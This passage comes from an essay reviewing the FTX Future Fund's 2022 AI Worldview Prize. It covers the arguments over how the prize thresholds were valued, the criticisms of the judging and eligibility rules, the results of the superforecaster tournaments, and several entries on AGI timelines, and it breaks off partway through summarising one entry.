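Owen Cotton-Barratt defended the emphasis on large shifts. He argued that an update 10% of the way to a threshold is worth only about 1% as much as an update that goes all the way, because the value grows with the square of the distance. A small shift changes only a few decisions and improves each only slightly. Small shifts also tend to cancel out. A hundred independent shifts, each 1% of the way to the threshold and equally likely to go up or down, typically leave a person only about 10% of the way there.

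When another reader asked for an explanation, he gave an example. A funder thinks that one of two worlds is real, S (AGI comes soon) or L (AGI comes late), and gives each a 50% chance. Some projects help only in S and others only in L. Suppose returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of the money spent on a world does the same amount of good there. If p is the probability of S and x is the share of the budget spent on it, the expected value is

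p·ln(x) + (1 − p)·ln(1 − x)

This is highest when x equals p, so at 50% the funder splits the money evenly. Now some argument moves p to 51%. The funder shifts 1% of the budget from L to S, and that 1% does about 1% more good than before. A move to 60% shifts 10% of the budget and improves it by roughly 10%. Working the formula through for a budget of $100 million gives:

| New probability of S | Gain from moving the money | Same benefit as an extra |
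|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.0002 | $20,000 |
| 60% | 0.0201 | $2.0 million |
| 100% | 0.693 | $100 million |

In the example, a move from 50% to 60% is ten times as large as a move from 50% to 51%, and about 100 times as valuable. Lukas Finnveden noted that the example depends on logarithmic returns, though he thought the roughly quadratic pattern applied more widely. Cotton-Barratt said he had meant to state that assumption, and that any reasonably smooth returns should give the same pattern for small shifts.

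Finnveden also qualified the square law by noting that it describes the benefit as the funder would judge it. Suppose the funder is at 50% but an onlooker believes the right number is 60%. The onlooker thinks the budget is badly split and that the first dollars to move will do the most good. By the formula, the onlooker values the funder's first step, from 50% to 51%, about 19 times as much as the funder does (Finnveden had guessed perhaps ten). That step delivers almost a fifth of the benefit of going to 60%, compared with about 1% for the last step, from 59% to 60%. So people who want a large funder to be well informed, and who think they know which way it is wrong, have good reason to value small corrections that the funder would consider hardly worth paying for.

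The same formula applies to the prize's own thresholds if the two worlds are "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" and the fund initially splits its money 15 to 85 between them. This simplifies how a foundation spends, so the comparison is rough. A move to 35% is about four times as valuable as a move to 7%, and a move to 75% is about 30 times as valuable as the move to 7%. The fund offered equal money for the moves to 7% and 35%, and only three times as much for the move to 75%. Cotton-Barratt's argument therefore supports paying disproportionately more for large shifts, but by his standard the fund's schedule offered too little for the largest ones.

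Sempere replied that he did not dispute that big shifts were more valuable, but he distinguished what the fund would value most from what it should reward. He thought that paying for information would be less vulnerable to quirks in the rules than paying for changed minds. Cotton-Barratt had already suggested a compromise in which the size of the overall update would set the total pool, and the credit would be divided among the entries that produced it. This would solve the problem of two entries that cross a threshold only together. It would not help a writer who knows both sides, because each concession would still shrink the pool. Beckstead did not take part in the exchange.

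### Arguments that could not move a number

Other readers thought the fund was asking for the wrong kind of argument, regardless of how it paid. Michael Dickens noticed that an entry could not win by arguing for work on different aspects of AI, or by arguing that AI is as important as the fund thinks but another cause is even more important.

Dickens then gave an example in numbers. Cutting the risk from 15% to 1.5% would make work on AI safety a tenth as valuable per dollar. So would a tenfold increase in what the fund expected it to cost to solve the problem. He guessed that the cost estimate would be much easier to shift, since few people could defend any figure with confidence, but the fund offered no threshold prize for shifting it. (He added a caution. If the whole problem cost $1 billion, which the fund could afford, and the real shortage was grantmakers' time, a tenfold change in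 cost would matter less than tenfold.)

A commenter called weeatquince drew up a longer list of excluded arguments:

- The main danger might lie in the conditions that make AI risky, such as a new cold war.
- Perhaps nobody can do much to reduce the risk.
- Long-range forecasts of technology might be too unreliable to guide decisions at all.
- Some other threat might be more pressing.
- Longtermism itself might be false.

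Any of these, if correct, should have changed where the fund's money went. The commenter accepted that a broader contest would be harder to run and did not firmly believe that the fund should broaden this one. But the commenter worried that the contest would change little if the strongest arguments were ineligible, and that the fund might then decide not to pay for the arguments it had needed.

David Johnston objected that a probability's usefulness to a funder depends on the reasons behind it. One person might put the chance of an AI takeover at 50% because they have no idea. Another might reach 50% because they give even odds to a specific theory that any sufficiently capable AI ends in disaster unless it is very well aligned. The second estimate suggests trying to halt AI development until people know more, while the first gives a funder no guidance. Johnston proposed prizes for changes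 in strategy, such as an answer to whether delaying AGI by a few years would help much, but he conceded that it was probably too hard to specify in advance which changes would deserve one.

Phil Goetz went further in a post on 13 November, two days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. He believed the fund had settled on one way of thinking about AI and just wanted "help tweaking its Gantt chart". In his view, most work on AI safety rests on a philosophical tradition that prizes certainty and control. He also thought that keeping minds superior to ours under permanent control would be wrong even if it worked. He asked what the judges would make of an entry about metaphysics and the foundations of morality.

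Some of these arguments had a better chance than their proponents thought. A commenter called howdoyousay?, who worked in the field, would not have entered an argument that aligning AI is probably impossible, because the contest seemed to be about other things. But if nobody can align AGI, the 15% is surely too low, so this argument bore directly on the upper thresholds. *Is AI forecasting a waste of effort on the margin?* (Emrik, 2022) expanded on an objection Emrik had first raised in a comment on the announcement. The comment noted that a cheap, working solution to the alignment problem should greatly lower the risk figure. A technical breakthrough could therefore have qualified. Emrik objected that the contest looked like a forecasting competition and might draw people from finding solutions to forecasting.

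The commenter howdoyousay? had similarly argued that moving the risk figure to 7% or 35% might change AI's share of the budget, but that the fund would still want good solutions either way. The commenter also argued that ideas about governing AI would outlast the date estimates, which advances in AI would soon make obsolete, and that people who had worked on subjects like nuclear non-proliferation might already have such ideas.

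Beckstead's reply to Dickens, that the team wanted a simple contest first, answers Johnston reasonably well, since Johnston himself could not say how to write the rules for strategic arguments. It is a weaker answer to Dickens and weeatquince. An expected cost is also a number, and the fund could have published its estimate and drawn lines around it. The $50,000 awards were open to work on any of these subjects that informed the fund's overall view, so an argument about cost was not worthless to its author. It was worth a tenth of the smallest threshold prize. (Open Philanthropy later set the first prizes in its replacement contest at the same $50,000.)

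Grant Fleming found a different gap, in the rule against dangerous information. The fund would not reward any analysis whose publication it thought did more harm than good, and it asked people not to post concrete proposals for building AGI. Fleming thought one of the best cases for later AGI dates was that today's neural networks lack some critical component that researchers are ignoring. Making that case requires describing the component, which might help somebody build it. The rules partly addressed this by letting people who felt strongly that their analysis should stay private submit it through a form. But the fund did not explain how its rule about harmful publication would apply to an unpublished entry.

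### Paying people to disagree

Beckstead and colleagues admitted in a footnote that the schedule might encourage people to hold views different from the fund's own. They thought this was hard to avoid because they wanted information that would change their decisions. Anyone who agreed with them could still try for the $200,000 reference prize.

Pablo Stafforini disputed the assumption that an argument has to change a funder's probabilities to change its decisions. It can also change them by making the funder more confident in the probabilities it already has. A fund that expects its beliefs to stay the same has less reason to hold money back, so it might give away more now. It might also stop running contests of this kind. He suggested also paying for analysis that made the fund significantly more confident in its current numbers. Charlie Dougherty compared the existing rules to scientific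 journals that publish new claims and ignore confirmations, and proposed a prize for a better argument for what the fund already believed.

Beckstead called Stafforini's comment reasonable and gave two reasons for leaving the rules alone. A prize for making the fund's views firmer would have complicated the contest and been hard to explain. He also thought that seeing the best arguments against his views would strengthen them most, and the contest already sought those arguments. The second reason holds only if the best opponents enter. Otherwise, the fund will become overconfident from seeing its views survive weak objections.

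A reader called helmetedhornbill asked whether a big shift in probabilities that rests on a shaky argument might beat a smaller shift with a sounder basis. Beckstead replied that plausibility, argument and soundness would all affect how far his probabilities moved, so a shaky argument should not produce a big shift. This answer is sufficient if the judge is careful.

Jay Bailey wrote that half a million dollars can easily change what a person believes through motivated reasoning. He expected to feel tempted to pick a number outside the fund's lines and then do research that supported it. His remedy was to write down his own three probabilities before looking at the fund's, and he reposted the questions without the fund's answers so that others could do the same. This protects an entrant's initial estimate, but the temptation returns when they write the entry. Someone who honestly arrives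 at 30% for the risk has no guaranteed prize to aim for, but would have one if they talked themselves up to 36%. Neither the footnote nor any of Beckstead's replies addressed this, and payment by the bit would have reduced the temptation only partly, since a more extreme conclusion would still have paid more.

The contest could also have affected how people treated one another's drafts. Geoffrey Miller said that Forum users normally post an early version, take criticism and revise. With this much money available, he suggested, rivals might withhold useful advice or attack a competing essay, and a reader whose suggestion saved the argument of a winning essay would get nothing unless the author made them a co-author. He thought the simplest fix was to judge only the first version. Beckstead took a different view a month later, when another reader asked whether early entries had an advantage.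 He replied that there was no official rule, but that debating an entry in the comments could make it more convincing, so posting early helped an author somewhat.

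## Who would judge, and whom they could hear

The discussion under an entry also helped decide whether the fund would read it at all. Beckstead and colleagues did not plan to read everything people wrote for the prize. They expected a large award to come about in roughly five steps:

1. The author would publish the entry on the EA Forum or on one of two related sites, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, with the tag "Future Fund worldview prize". An author who published elsewhere could fill in a form, and the fund would post the entry or a link to it on the EA Forum.
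2. The entry would attract a lot of approval from readers, or someone the team trusted would recommend it.
3. The team would engage seriously with the argument and probably talk to the author.
4. The team would change its mind.
5. The fund would name the winners in a blog post.

The fund's decisions would be final. It would not explain why an entry had won nothing or had not been read closely, so unsuccessful authors would not know whether the fund had rejected their arguments or never considered them. Onlookers wouldn't know either, so a list of winners would not have shown them how much criticism the three probabilities had withstood.

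On 6 October, nearly two weeks after the announcement, an entrant called cveres complained that the site did not offer the prize's tag. The last edit to the tag's page, EA Forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* (2022), came about ten hours later, so somebody probably fixed the problem that morning.

Beckstead and colleagues' first answer to what could change their views was "We don't know", but they also described what tended to persuade them, without making any of it a requirement. They liked deductively valid arguments that were easy to summarise and whose authors examined each premise carefully, with Carlsmith's report as the model. They liked explicit probabilities and fair treatment of opposing views, and disliked appeals to authority. They also thought even a small group of technical experts might persuade them by reaching quite different conclusions, ideally while explaining the errors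 in the sources the fund relied on.

### Votes as a filter

A commenter called Finngoeslong thought the fund needed to commit to reading every entry, even if an intern only skimmed each one for ten minutes. Otherwise, Finngoeslong argued, it would never see ideas from unknown people, who would also put less effort into their entries. The commenter cited the Cause Exploration Prizes, a contest Open Philanthropy had recently run. By this account, half the winners had attracted almost no votes or discussion on the Forum, and forecasters had not expected them to win. Open Philanthropy might easily have missed them if it had not promised to read everything.

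Geoffrey Miller defended the votes. He thought there might be hundreds or thousands of submissions, and that many experts on the subject spent time on the three sites, so their votes and comments would help the judges find essays that excited people and had no obvious flaws. Guy Raveh replied that the only experts on those sites already shared the fund's views or were more pessimistic, so relying on them would introduce a large bias.

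Miller's argument about comments was stronger than the one about votes. A comment that exposes a mistake is useful no matter who writes it, but votes mostly show what a community likes, and the fund wanted to hear, among other things, that this community was wrong. The fund could also have had someone skim every entry. At ten minutes each, one person could skim 1,700 essays, roughly the number of applications to the fund's open call, in seven working weeks. Ten minutes is too short to judge whether a long argument is sound, but it is enough to notice that an unpopular essay deserves a proper reading.

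Another problem was that few people finish long entries. *AI X-Risk: Integrating on the Shoulders of Giants*, a 47-minute read that TD_Pilditch posted on 1 November, is listed on the EA Forum's page for the tag with 34 points and no comments. The judges would have known that some readers approved of it, but they would have had no criticism there to work from.

### The superforecaster panel

The team expected entrants to doubt that people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI risk would admit the spending was a mistake, so it arranged for Good Judgment Inc., a forecasting company, to select a panel of superforecasters. The panel would independently judge some of the entries and look for anyone who had won nothing but would have won if the panel had judged the contest.

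The panel's recommended awards of $200,000 or more were for entrants whom the fund had refused a threshold prize. Beckstead and colleagues wrote that the fund "will" make these awards, which reads like a commitment. But elsewhere in the rules they left all prizes to the fund's final discretion and did not say which rule took precedence.

The panel gave entrants some protection against a stubborn judge. An entrant with a sound case that AGI is far away might fail to convince Beckstead and still collect $200,000, which is 40% of the smaller threshold prize and 13% of the larger one. But the panel could not make Beckstead change his mind, so the fund might pay for the argument and go on spending as before. The panel also could not cancel a prize the fund had given to a weak argument.

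The panel would review only entries with many votes or a nomination, so the fund and the panel would probably both miss an entry by an unknown author whom Forum readers ignored.

A commenter called rgb considered the panel a credible sign of good faith, but pointed out that the announcement did not explain what a superforecaster was, so people outside the community might think FTX had made the word up. Raveh doubted that an explanation would help, because he did not believe anyone could be predictably good at reasoning under uncertainty in fields where they had no expertise. Beckstead and colleagues claimed less for the panel, which they thought of as "a lay jury of smart, calibrated, impartial people".

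### Judges with one outlook

The philosopher David Thorstad asked for judges who worried less about AI than a typical effective altruist. He argued that people within the movement tend to hold similar opinions that many outsiders do not share, and that people struggle to evaluate views radically different from their own. One of his suggestions was to put a less worried superforecaster on the judging panel. Another commenter, Ardenlk, wanted advisers or judges who were more comfortable with arguments outside the style of analytic philosophy.

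Miller proposed famous judges such as Elon Musk and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. He also suggested perhaps including sceptics about AI risk, such as Steven Pinker and Gary Marcus. He wanted these judges mainly for publicity and thought they should have little influence over who won.

Beckstead and colleagues had explained in the announcement why they would judge the contest themselves. They did not want others to treat their judgement as authoritative, and they focused on their own probabilities because they thought this would teach them the most. This partly answers Raveh's objection to spending so much on changing one person's mind. The fund was buying advice for itself, and a judge with different beliefs could not have told it whether its own beliefs had changed.

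That is a good reason to measure the change in Beckstead's probabilities, but a much weaker reason to let him and the people he trusted choose which arguments he read. The fund could have asked a few sceptics to nominate entries he had to consider, and still left the prize decisions to him. Thorstad's worry about judges who share an outlook applies most strongly to the choice of what he read, because an entry rejected at that stage would never reach a judge.

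Greg Colbourn suspected a bias in the other direction. He thought large, prestigious philanthropic organisations tend towards a conservatism that rules out a "doom-laden outlook", so the fund might already have all the information it needed and still not allow itself to adopt frightening numbers. Miller agreed that such psychological and cultural biases might stop a logically compelling case for higher risk from winning.

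### What would change Beckstead's mind?

The most upvoted reply to Beckstead's request for possible failures came from Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. He had started to write a case for high risk but got stuck because he did not know Beckstead's cruxes, the beliefs that would change Beckstead's conclusion if they changed. Habryka thought the two of them had probably read mostly the same arguments, so some other belief must explain their disagreement.

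Beckstead referred him to Carlsmith's premises, which gave entrants a structure, but Beckstead did not publish his own probabilities for them. An entrant who wanted to move him from 15% to 35% could not tell which essay to write, because that depended on whether Beckstead expected developers to solve the technical problem, developers to hold back dangerous systems, or people to regain control after an early disaster.

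Zach Stein-Perlman also believed there were decisive reasons to expect earlier AGI and higher risk, but said he did not know Beckstead's cruxes. Another commenter, MichaelStJules, asked why that mattered, since if the reasons were decisive, Stein-Perlman could surely write a persuasive argument without knowing the cruxes, though perhaps with much more work. Stein-Perlman agreed, but said he would mostly be pointing to evidence that Beckstead already knew and found less persuasive than Stein-Perlman did. He added that he might have to imagine every possible reason for their disagreement and answer each one.

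Nuño Sempere asked for a post about "what actually drives your probabilities", rather than the reasons Beckstead thought would most convince others. People often hold a view for one reason and defend it with another, so an entry that refutes the stated reason may not change the view.

Yonatan Cale thought that changing Beckstead's mind might require a back-and-forth conversation. He asked where Beckstead disagreed with Nate Soares's essay *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, which argues that disaster can come about in many separate ways, so avoiding one of them is not enough. Cale then started a small contest of his own. He put the chance of doom at 80% or perhaps more, and offered up to $100 to anyone who could bring one of his estimates down to the fund's range or below. He invited people to comment, contact him directly or send voice messages. Within four days he was discussing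 the question with one person, and Raveh had offered to talk to him by video or in person.

Nathan Young suggested that the fund fly in each author who won more than $5,000 and meet with them for an hour. If the author could shift the fund's beliefs by the same amount again, measured in evidence rather than percentage points, they would receive the same prize again. He thought conversation would convey more than writing, including the emotions behind an intellectual position.

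The fund also expected to talk to authors, but only after their entries had impressed somebody. Habryka and Cale needed information before they started writing. A short list of Beckstead's probabilities for Carlsmith's premises would have given every entrant some of it at once, and would have taken far less effort than a round of meetings. It could not have replaced conversation entirely, because people do not always know what would change their minds until they hear it.

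### Three months to disagree

The commenter Linch suggested that the contest needed six months or a year to attract entries that would change the fund's mind. He put the probability of this explanation below 50%, but considered it more likely than the others people had proposed. Most possible entrants had a job or were in school, and even those who could take a month off would need time to arrange it. Some ideas also improve when people set them aside and return to them, so 100 hours over a year may produce a better argument than 100 hours over three months.

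Linch argued that a short contest best suited people who already had a counterargument in mind or in draft. The prize money might motivate them to make it rigorous, but it would do much less to produce new arguments. He understood why the fund was in a hurry, since it would waste money and people's work every day it was wrong about AI.

MichaelStJules asked how many hours a winning entry would take, given how substantial the reports behind the fund's views were. Beckstead was very unsure, but said that articles would not necessarily have to be very long to convince the team, perhaps because Open Philanthropy had already been so thorough. That makes three months more reasonable for someone who has found a single serious error in an existing report, though replacing the report with a different account of AI would still take far longer.

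Peter Wildeford suggested that the fund promise to run the contest again the next year if nobody won the largest prizes. This would have kept the early deadline for people with drafts and given everyone else a later one to work towards.

### Outsiders and the submission form

Miles Brundage, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, said that the style of parts of the announcement would predictably put off readers outside effective altruism and its neighbouring communities. The announcement cited an essay that used the acronym PASTA for AI that automates science, and a very long report that Ajeya Cotra had published as several Google Docs. Phrases such as "all of this AI stuff" would also seem strange to outsiders. He conceded that the state of the literature was partly to blame, and he was not sure how much the fund wanted to engage with outsiders. Raveh reported that people elsewhere online had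 objected to the conditional probability itself, because they thought it made no sense to put a number on events so uncertain and poorly defined.

Leon Lang thought it was a mistake to accept only work posted on the three sites, because some people might not want to compete in public or be associated with those communities. On 24 September, he proposed adding a submission form. Miller replied with his defence of votes, and Lang answered that the fund could encourage people to use the sites while also accepting private entries. He guessed that only a few people would choose the form, so it would create little extra work.

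The announcement now includes a form, which the team probably added because of these comments. Beckstead's list of possible failures, posted the same day, began with not letting people publish elsewhere, which would have made little sense if the rules already allowed it. Another commenter, Noah Scales, later noted that the team seemed to have edited the announcement after he asked about it. The team had reserved the right to change the rules until 7 October, and after that only to clarify unclear conditions or fix strange results. If it followed this schedule, it added the form within the first two weeks, but it does not seem to have announced the change.

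The form met only some of Lang's concerns. Authors could now use a blog or an academic preprint site, but the fund would still post the entry or a link on the EA Forum. Only entries that fell under the rule on dangerous information could stay private. Open Philanthropy had used a similar system for the Cause Exploration Prizes. Its *Rules & FAQs* allowed authors to attach their work to a form and have it published on the Forum for them, including under a pseudonym or anonymously. The Future Fund's terms did not offer pseudonymous or anonymous publication, and they gave the fund the right to use winners' names and likenesses.

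A few people apparently used the new route. Beckstead's EA Forum profile lists three posts labelled as prize submissions, including one called "AI predictions".

A form can only help people who have heard of the contest. Ardenlk suggested advertising it in AI laboratories and universities, and outside the United States and Britain. Max Kearney wanted the fund to spend part of its budget on identifying people likely to have especially compelling arguments, finding someone in the movement's network who could approach them, and perhaps arranging a dinner to explain the contest. Of all these proposals, Kearney's best suited experts who thought the subject was silly, since they were unlikely to see the announcement on their own and would need a reason to take it seriously.

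### Can argument move superforecasters?

The panel could help an overlooked entrant only if superforecasters found the entry convincing. When the fund announced the prize, the Forecasting Research Institute was already testing how much superforecasters and experts could change each other's minds about the same kind of question. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 169 participants. Some were superforecasters and others were experts, mostly on particular threats such as AI or nuclear war.

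The participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. They had incentives to forecast accurately and to write explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that the hope was for the experts to contribute knowledge, the superforecasters to contribute skill at prediction, and the two groups to converge on good estimates.

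They hardly converged at all. Karger (2023), in *Forecasting Existential Risks*, reported that the largest disagreement was about AI, and asked why the experts' much higher estimates had left the superforecasters so unmoved. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the superforecasters' estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2100 as 2.13%, and the domain experts' as 12%. A catastrophe here meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. On human extinction from any cause by 2100, the figures were 1% and 6%, as Karger and his interviewer discussed in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. (Open Philanthropy later gave the institute $75,000 for its work on the tournament.)

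These questions, unlike the prize's, do not assume that AGI arrives by 2070, and a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity might leave its long-term future intact. Still, the answers suggest that a panel of superforecasters could have started far below Beckstead's 15%. Moving somebody from 2.13% to 35% takes 4.6 bits of evidence, compared with 1.6 bits when starting from 15%. A forecaster with coherent beliefs who starts at 2.13% can give themselves at most a 6% chance of ever reaching 35%.

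An entrant who wanted to lower the risk figure would have faced a different problem, because a panel that already put the risk at 2% would probably agree with an essay arguing for 3% but would hardly have changed its mind. The rules did not settle whether such an essay deserved a prize. Beckstead and colleagues gave a large enough shift in the superforecasters' own probabilities as one example of what might count. If the panel could also reward an argument that should have changed Beckstead's mind, it offered good protection to people who thought the fund worried too much, but much less to people like Colbourn, who thought it worried too little.

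The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller group, chosen because its members disagreed strongly. Eleven participants, nine of them superforecasters, were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and eleven were concerned that it would. The main aim this time was to find out what drove the disagreement, much as Habryka had wanted to do with Beckstead. The two sides still disagreed strongly at the end.

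Superforecasters also examined the argument behind Beckstead's 15%. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith 2023) summarizes their forecasts, which Good Judgment collected along with written reviews of Carlsmith's report. The forecasters gave probabilities for his premises, answered three further questions about when AGI would arrive, and estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from AGI that escapes human control. These topics were much the same as those of the prize's three questions, and Good Judgment would also have chosen the prize's panel. Open Philanthropy recommended a contract of $231,000 for the work, more than the Future Fund's guaranteed minimum of $195,000 in prizes.

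Carlsmith included a spreadsheet of each forecaster's probabilities, with links to their individual reviews where available, so anyone who wanted to change a forecaster's mind could see which premise to argue about. Habryka could not do this with Beckstead. But the forecasters gave their estimates after reading the report, so the estimates do not show how much it changed their minds. This makes them weaker evidence about persuasion than the tournament, and neither project used the prize's panel.

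The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and domain experts did about equally well overall on the 38 short-range tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025. This counts against Raveh's view that nobody can reason predictably well outside their own field, but it gives little reason to prefer superforecasters to specialists.

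The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved on individual performance by about one standard deviation, which favours a panel over a single judge like Beckstead. Simple statistical rules also did well, partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that did not happen or trends that continued. But participants' accuracy on the short-range questions did not correlate with their beliefs about existential risk. If the panel and Beckstead had disagreed about an entry, the superforecasters' track records would not have shown who was right.

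## Entries about when AGI will arrive

The fund does not seem to have published a count of the entries. The best surviving evidence is the lists of posts under the prize's tag on three forums, which overlap and are all incomplete. The EA Forum's list has 24 posts. Four of these are announcements or a question about replacement funding, which leaves 20 possible entries. Five of the 20 are by cveres, the entrant who had complained about the missing tag. LessWrong's list has 15 posts, only three of which are also on the EA Forum's list. A recent copy of the Alignment Forum's page lists three posts, and an older copy lists four.

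The lists name about 40 texts, excluding the announcements, the question and a 2023 essay for the replacement contest that put the probability of AGI by 2043 below 1%. The number of entries may differ, because a tag does not prove that a text was written for the prize. LessWrong's record of the tag shows that users other than the authors added it to an essay by David Johnston and to one by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman. People also kept using the tag after FTX went bankrupt. One essay with the prize's name in its title was posted on 18 December, more than five weeks later.

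The tags may also miss some entries that people submitted by form. Ketan Ramakrishnan, of the fund's team, posted three such entries to the EA Forum within twelve minutes on 5 November. FTX filed for bankruptcy six days later, so any form entries that arrived after those three may never have been posted.

Judging by their titles, about half of the 20 possible entries on the EA Forum dealt with when AGI will arrive. Few of them got many votes. The five posts by cveres, all sceptical about AGI, scored between 0 and 13 points, although they received 62 comments in total. Yuri Barzov's post, which predicted AGI by the end of the decade, also scored low, at −4.

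### A median of 2030

Five days after the announcement, porby posted *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon* (2022) on LessWrong and the EA Forum. Porby thought AGI was as likely to arrive before about 2030 as after (a median date of about 2030). Beckstead had not yet seen an argument for such an early date that persuaded him much, and porby tried to provide one.

Part of the argument concerns the limits of GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 is a transformer, a kind of neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. It runs through its whole network once for each piece, and each run takes a fixed amount of computation however hard the question is. But many problems need more steps as they get bigger. Long division, for example, takes more steps when the numbers have more digits. Past a certain size, the steps cannot fit into one run, which is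 part of the reason GPT-3 fails to divide large numbers in one go. GPT-3 also has no memory in which it can learn to store its internal state between runs, so each new run has only the text so far to work from.

These severe limits are reasons to expect AGI sooner rather than later if a system that has them can already do a great deal and engineers can loosen them with little effort. One way to do this is to have the model write out its intermediate steps. The network runs again for each piece of text, and the text serves as scratch paper, so a calculation too long for one run can continue over hundreds.

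If Beckstead had accepted porby's median, his probability of AGI by 2043 would have risen from 20% to more than 50%, past the 45% threshold for a $500,000 prize. To reach the 75% threshold, he would also have had to put at least half of the remaining 50% between 2030 and 2043.

The same text received 344 points and 141 comments on LessWrong, but only 14 points and one comment on the EA Forum. Readers who chose entries by their EA Forum votes could easily have missed one of the most popular entries in the contest.

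A sceptical commenter on the LessWrong copy wanted a permanent record of the prediction, with "no rationalising past this or taking it back". The commenter urged readers to save such posts in an internet archive so that people could later see whose forecasts deserved attention, and linked to a copy saved on 20 October 2022. The demand is reasonable, but checking the prediction later is a weaker test than the commenter implied. A median of 2030 means a 50% chance that AGI arrives after that, so its absence at the end of 2030 would be evidence against porby's forecast but would not refute it.

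In 2023, porby heavily revised the essay for Open Philanthropy's contest. The new version covered only timelines, improved some of the arguments and added a large section that porby redacted from the public copy. Grant Fleming had warned that an author might not be able to safely publish a good argument about timelines, and the redaction may be an example of this.

(Among the other timeline posts with LessWrong's tag, the best received was jacob_cannell's *AI Timelines via Cumulative Optimization Power: Less Long, More Short*, with 139 points. As the title suggests, it also favoured earlier dates.)

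### New inputs for Cotra's model

Marius Hobbhahn published *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022) on 16 November, five days after FTX's bankruptcy, and wrote that it "would have been a submission" to the prize. It was more useful than most entries to a reader like Beckstead, who had relied on Ajeya Cotra's model. Hobbhahn kept that model and changed its inputs, so anyone who disagreed with his dates could find which input was responsible.

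Cotra's model estimates how much computation it would take to train transformative AI and when somebody will be able to afford it. Each of its "anchors" ties the computation required to a different quantity. The lifetime anchor uses the computation a human brain performs from birth to adulthood, and the evolution anchor uses the computation performed over all of evolution. The genome anchor bases the size of the neural network on the amount of information in human DNA. The other three anchors assume a network roughly as powerful as a human brain and vary how long it must run before it gets feedback on its performance.

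Hobbhahn gave three versions of his own: a best guess, an aggressive version, and an "independent impression" that allowed for events outside the model, such as wars, pandemics and economic crises.

| | Cotra (2020) | Best guess | Aggressive | Independent impression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years for better algorithms to halve the computation needed | 2–3.5 | 1.3–1.6 | 1–1.3 | 1.3–1.6 |
| Years for a dollar to buy twice the computation | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 3 |
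| Computing speed the AI needs, compared with a brain | 10 times | 0.3 times | 0.1 times | 0.6 times |
| Weight on the evolution and genome anchors together | 20% | 4% | 4% | 6% |
| 50% chance by | 2052 | 2036 | 2032 | 2041 |
| 75% chance by | 2085 | 2052 | 2038 | 2058 |

In the third row, Cotra expected the AI to need about ten times the computing speed of a human brain, whereas Hobbhahn's best guess was about a third of a brain's, roughly 30 times less. He reasoned that people, unlike machines, have to learn from little data and cannot split the learning among thousands of copies, so evolution may have had to make the brain bigger than it would otherwise need to be. But he acknowledged that brains also have to run on very little energy and may therefore already be very efficient.

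The faster progress in algorithms matters almost as much over time. At the middle of each range, algorithms become about 12 times as efficient in a decade under Cotra's assumption and about 120 times as efficient under Hobbhahn's. He thought her figure left out the industry's work on specialised chips, compilers and programming tools. He also thought that language models were improving faster than the image-recognition systems behind the usual estimates. His last reason was that AI had begun to speed up its own development, for example by finding faster ways to multiply matrices, the operation that takes up most of a neural network's computing time.

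Hobbhahn gave less weight to the evolution anchor because the standard method for training neural networks is far more efficient than natural selection, and because engineers can use human knowledge to skip much of what had to evolve. He rejected the genome anchor almost entirely because he saw no plausible way to convert bytes of DNA into network parameters.

Only one of his disagreements, that hardware improvements would slow down, pointed to a later arrival of AGI. He said he had collected his disagreements before seeing where they led, and that he would have argued for later dates if they had pointed that way. There is no reason to doubt him, but a person can still notice errors more easily on one side. He also argued that people who work full-time on AI tend to expect AGI sooner, but this is weak evidence because people who expect it soon have more reason to work on AI.

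The prize Hobbhahn might have won depends on which column Beckstead accepted. A straight line between the published percentiles gives a chance of about 60% by 2043 for the best guess, which crosses the 45% line. The aggressive version is already above 75% by 2038, so it crosses the line for $1.5 million. The independent impression gives about 53%. (Cotra's own 2020 inputs give roughly 32% on the same method, well above Beckstead's 20%.)

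These dates, however, are estimates of when somebody could afford to train such a system. Hobbhahn guessed that it might take up to four more years for anyone to build it and for it to affect the economy, which the prize's definition required. With a four-year delay, the best guess stays well above 45% and the aggressive version above 75%. The independent impression, which best described his personal opinion, falls to about 45%, so it might or might not have qualified for the half-million-dollar prize.

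One reader thought computing power had already become sufficient, because GPT-3's computing power and data would be enough for a superhuman AI if somebody found the right algorithm. Forecasts of when computing power will be sufficient are therefore hard to test, since AGI's absence might mean only that nobody has found the algorithm. The only commenter on the EA Forum copy expanded on Hobbhahn's point about AI speeding up AI research. The commenter, who admitted to being no expert, thought a self-reinforcing process would need a model that understood the code that produced it and had some scientific intuition, and that this no longer seemed far away.

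### Symbols, Python and a probability near zero

The longest case for later dates was cveres's *The probability that Artificial General Intelligence will be developed by 2043 is extremely low* (2022), which argues that the probabilities of AGI by 2043 and by 2100 should both be "closer to zero". If Beckstead had agreed, his probability for 2043 would have fallen below 3%, the threshold for a $1.5 million prize, and his probability for 2100 would have fallen below the 30% threshold for that date.

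The essay starts from a dispute about what thinking requires. Some cognitive scientists believe that human reasoning depends on symbols and rules for combining them. For example, a person can conclude "A" from "A and B", whatever A and B mean, because the A in the conclusion is the same symbol as the A in the premise. cveres asked GPT-3 whether, if the moon is made of green cheese and cows chew cud, the moon is made of green cheese. GPT-3 answered no. Its answer seemed to depend on whether the conclusion was true rather than whether it followed from the premise.

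Gary Marcus, a critic of deep learning, thinks engineers will have to combine neural networks with explicit symbolic systems. Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun reply that networks can learn to handle symbols from examples, without any built-in rules. cveres tries to undermine that reply with computer code, in four steps:

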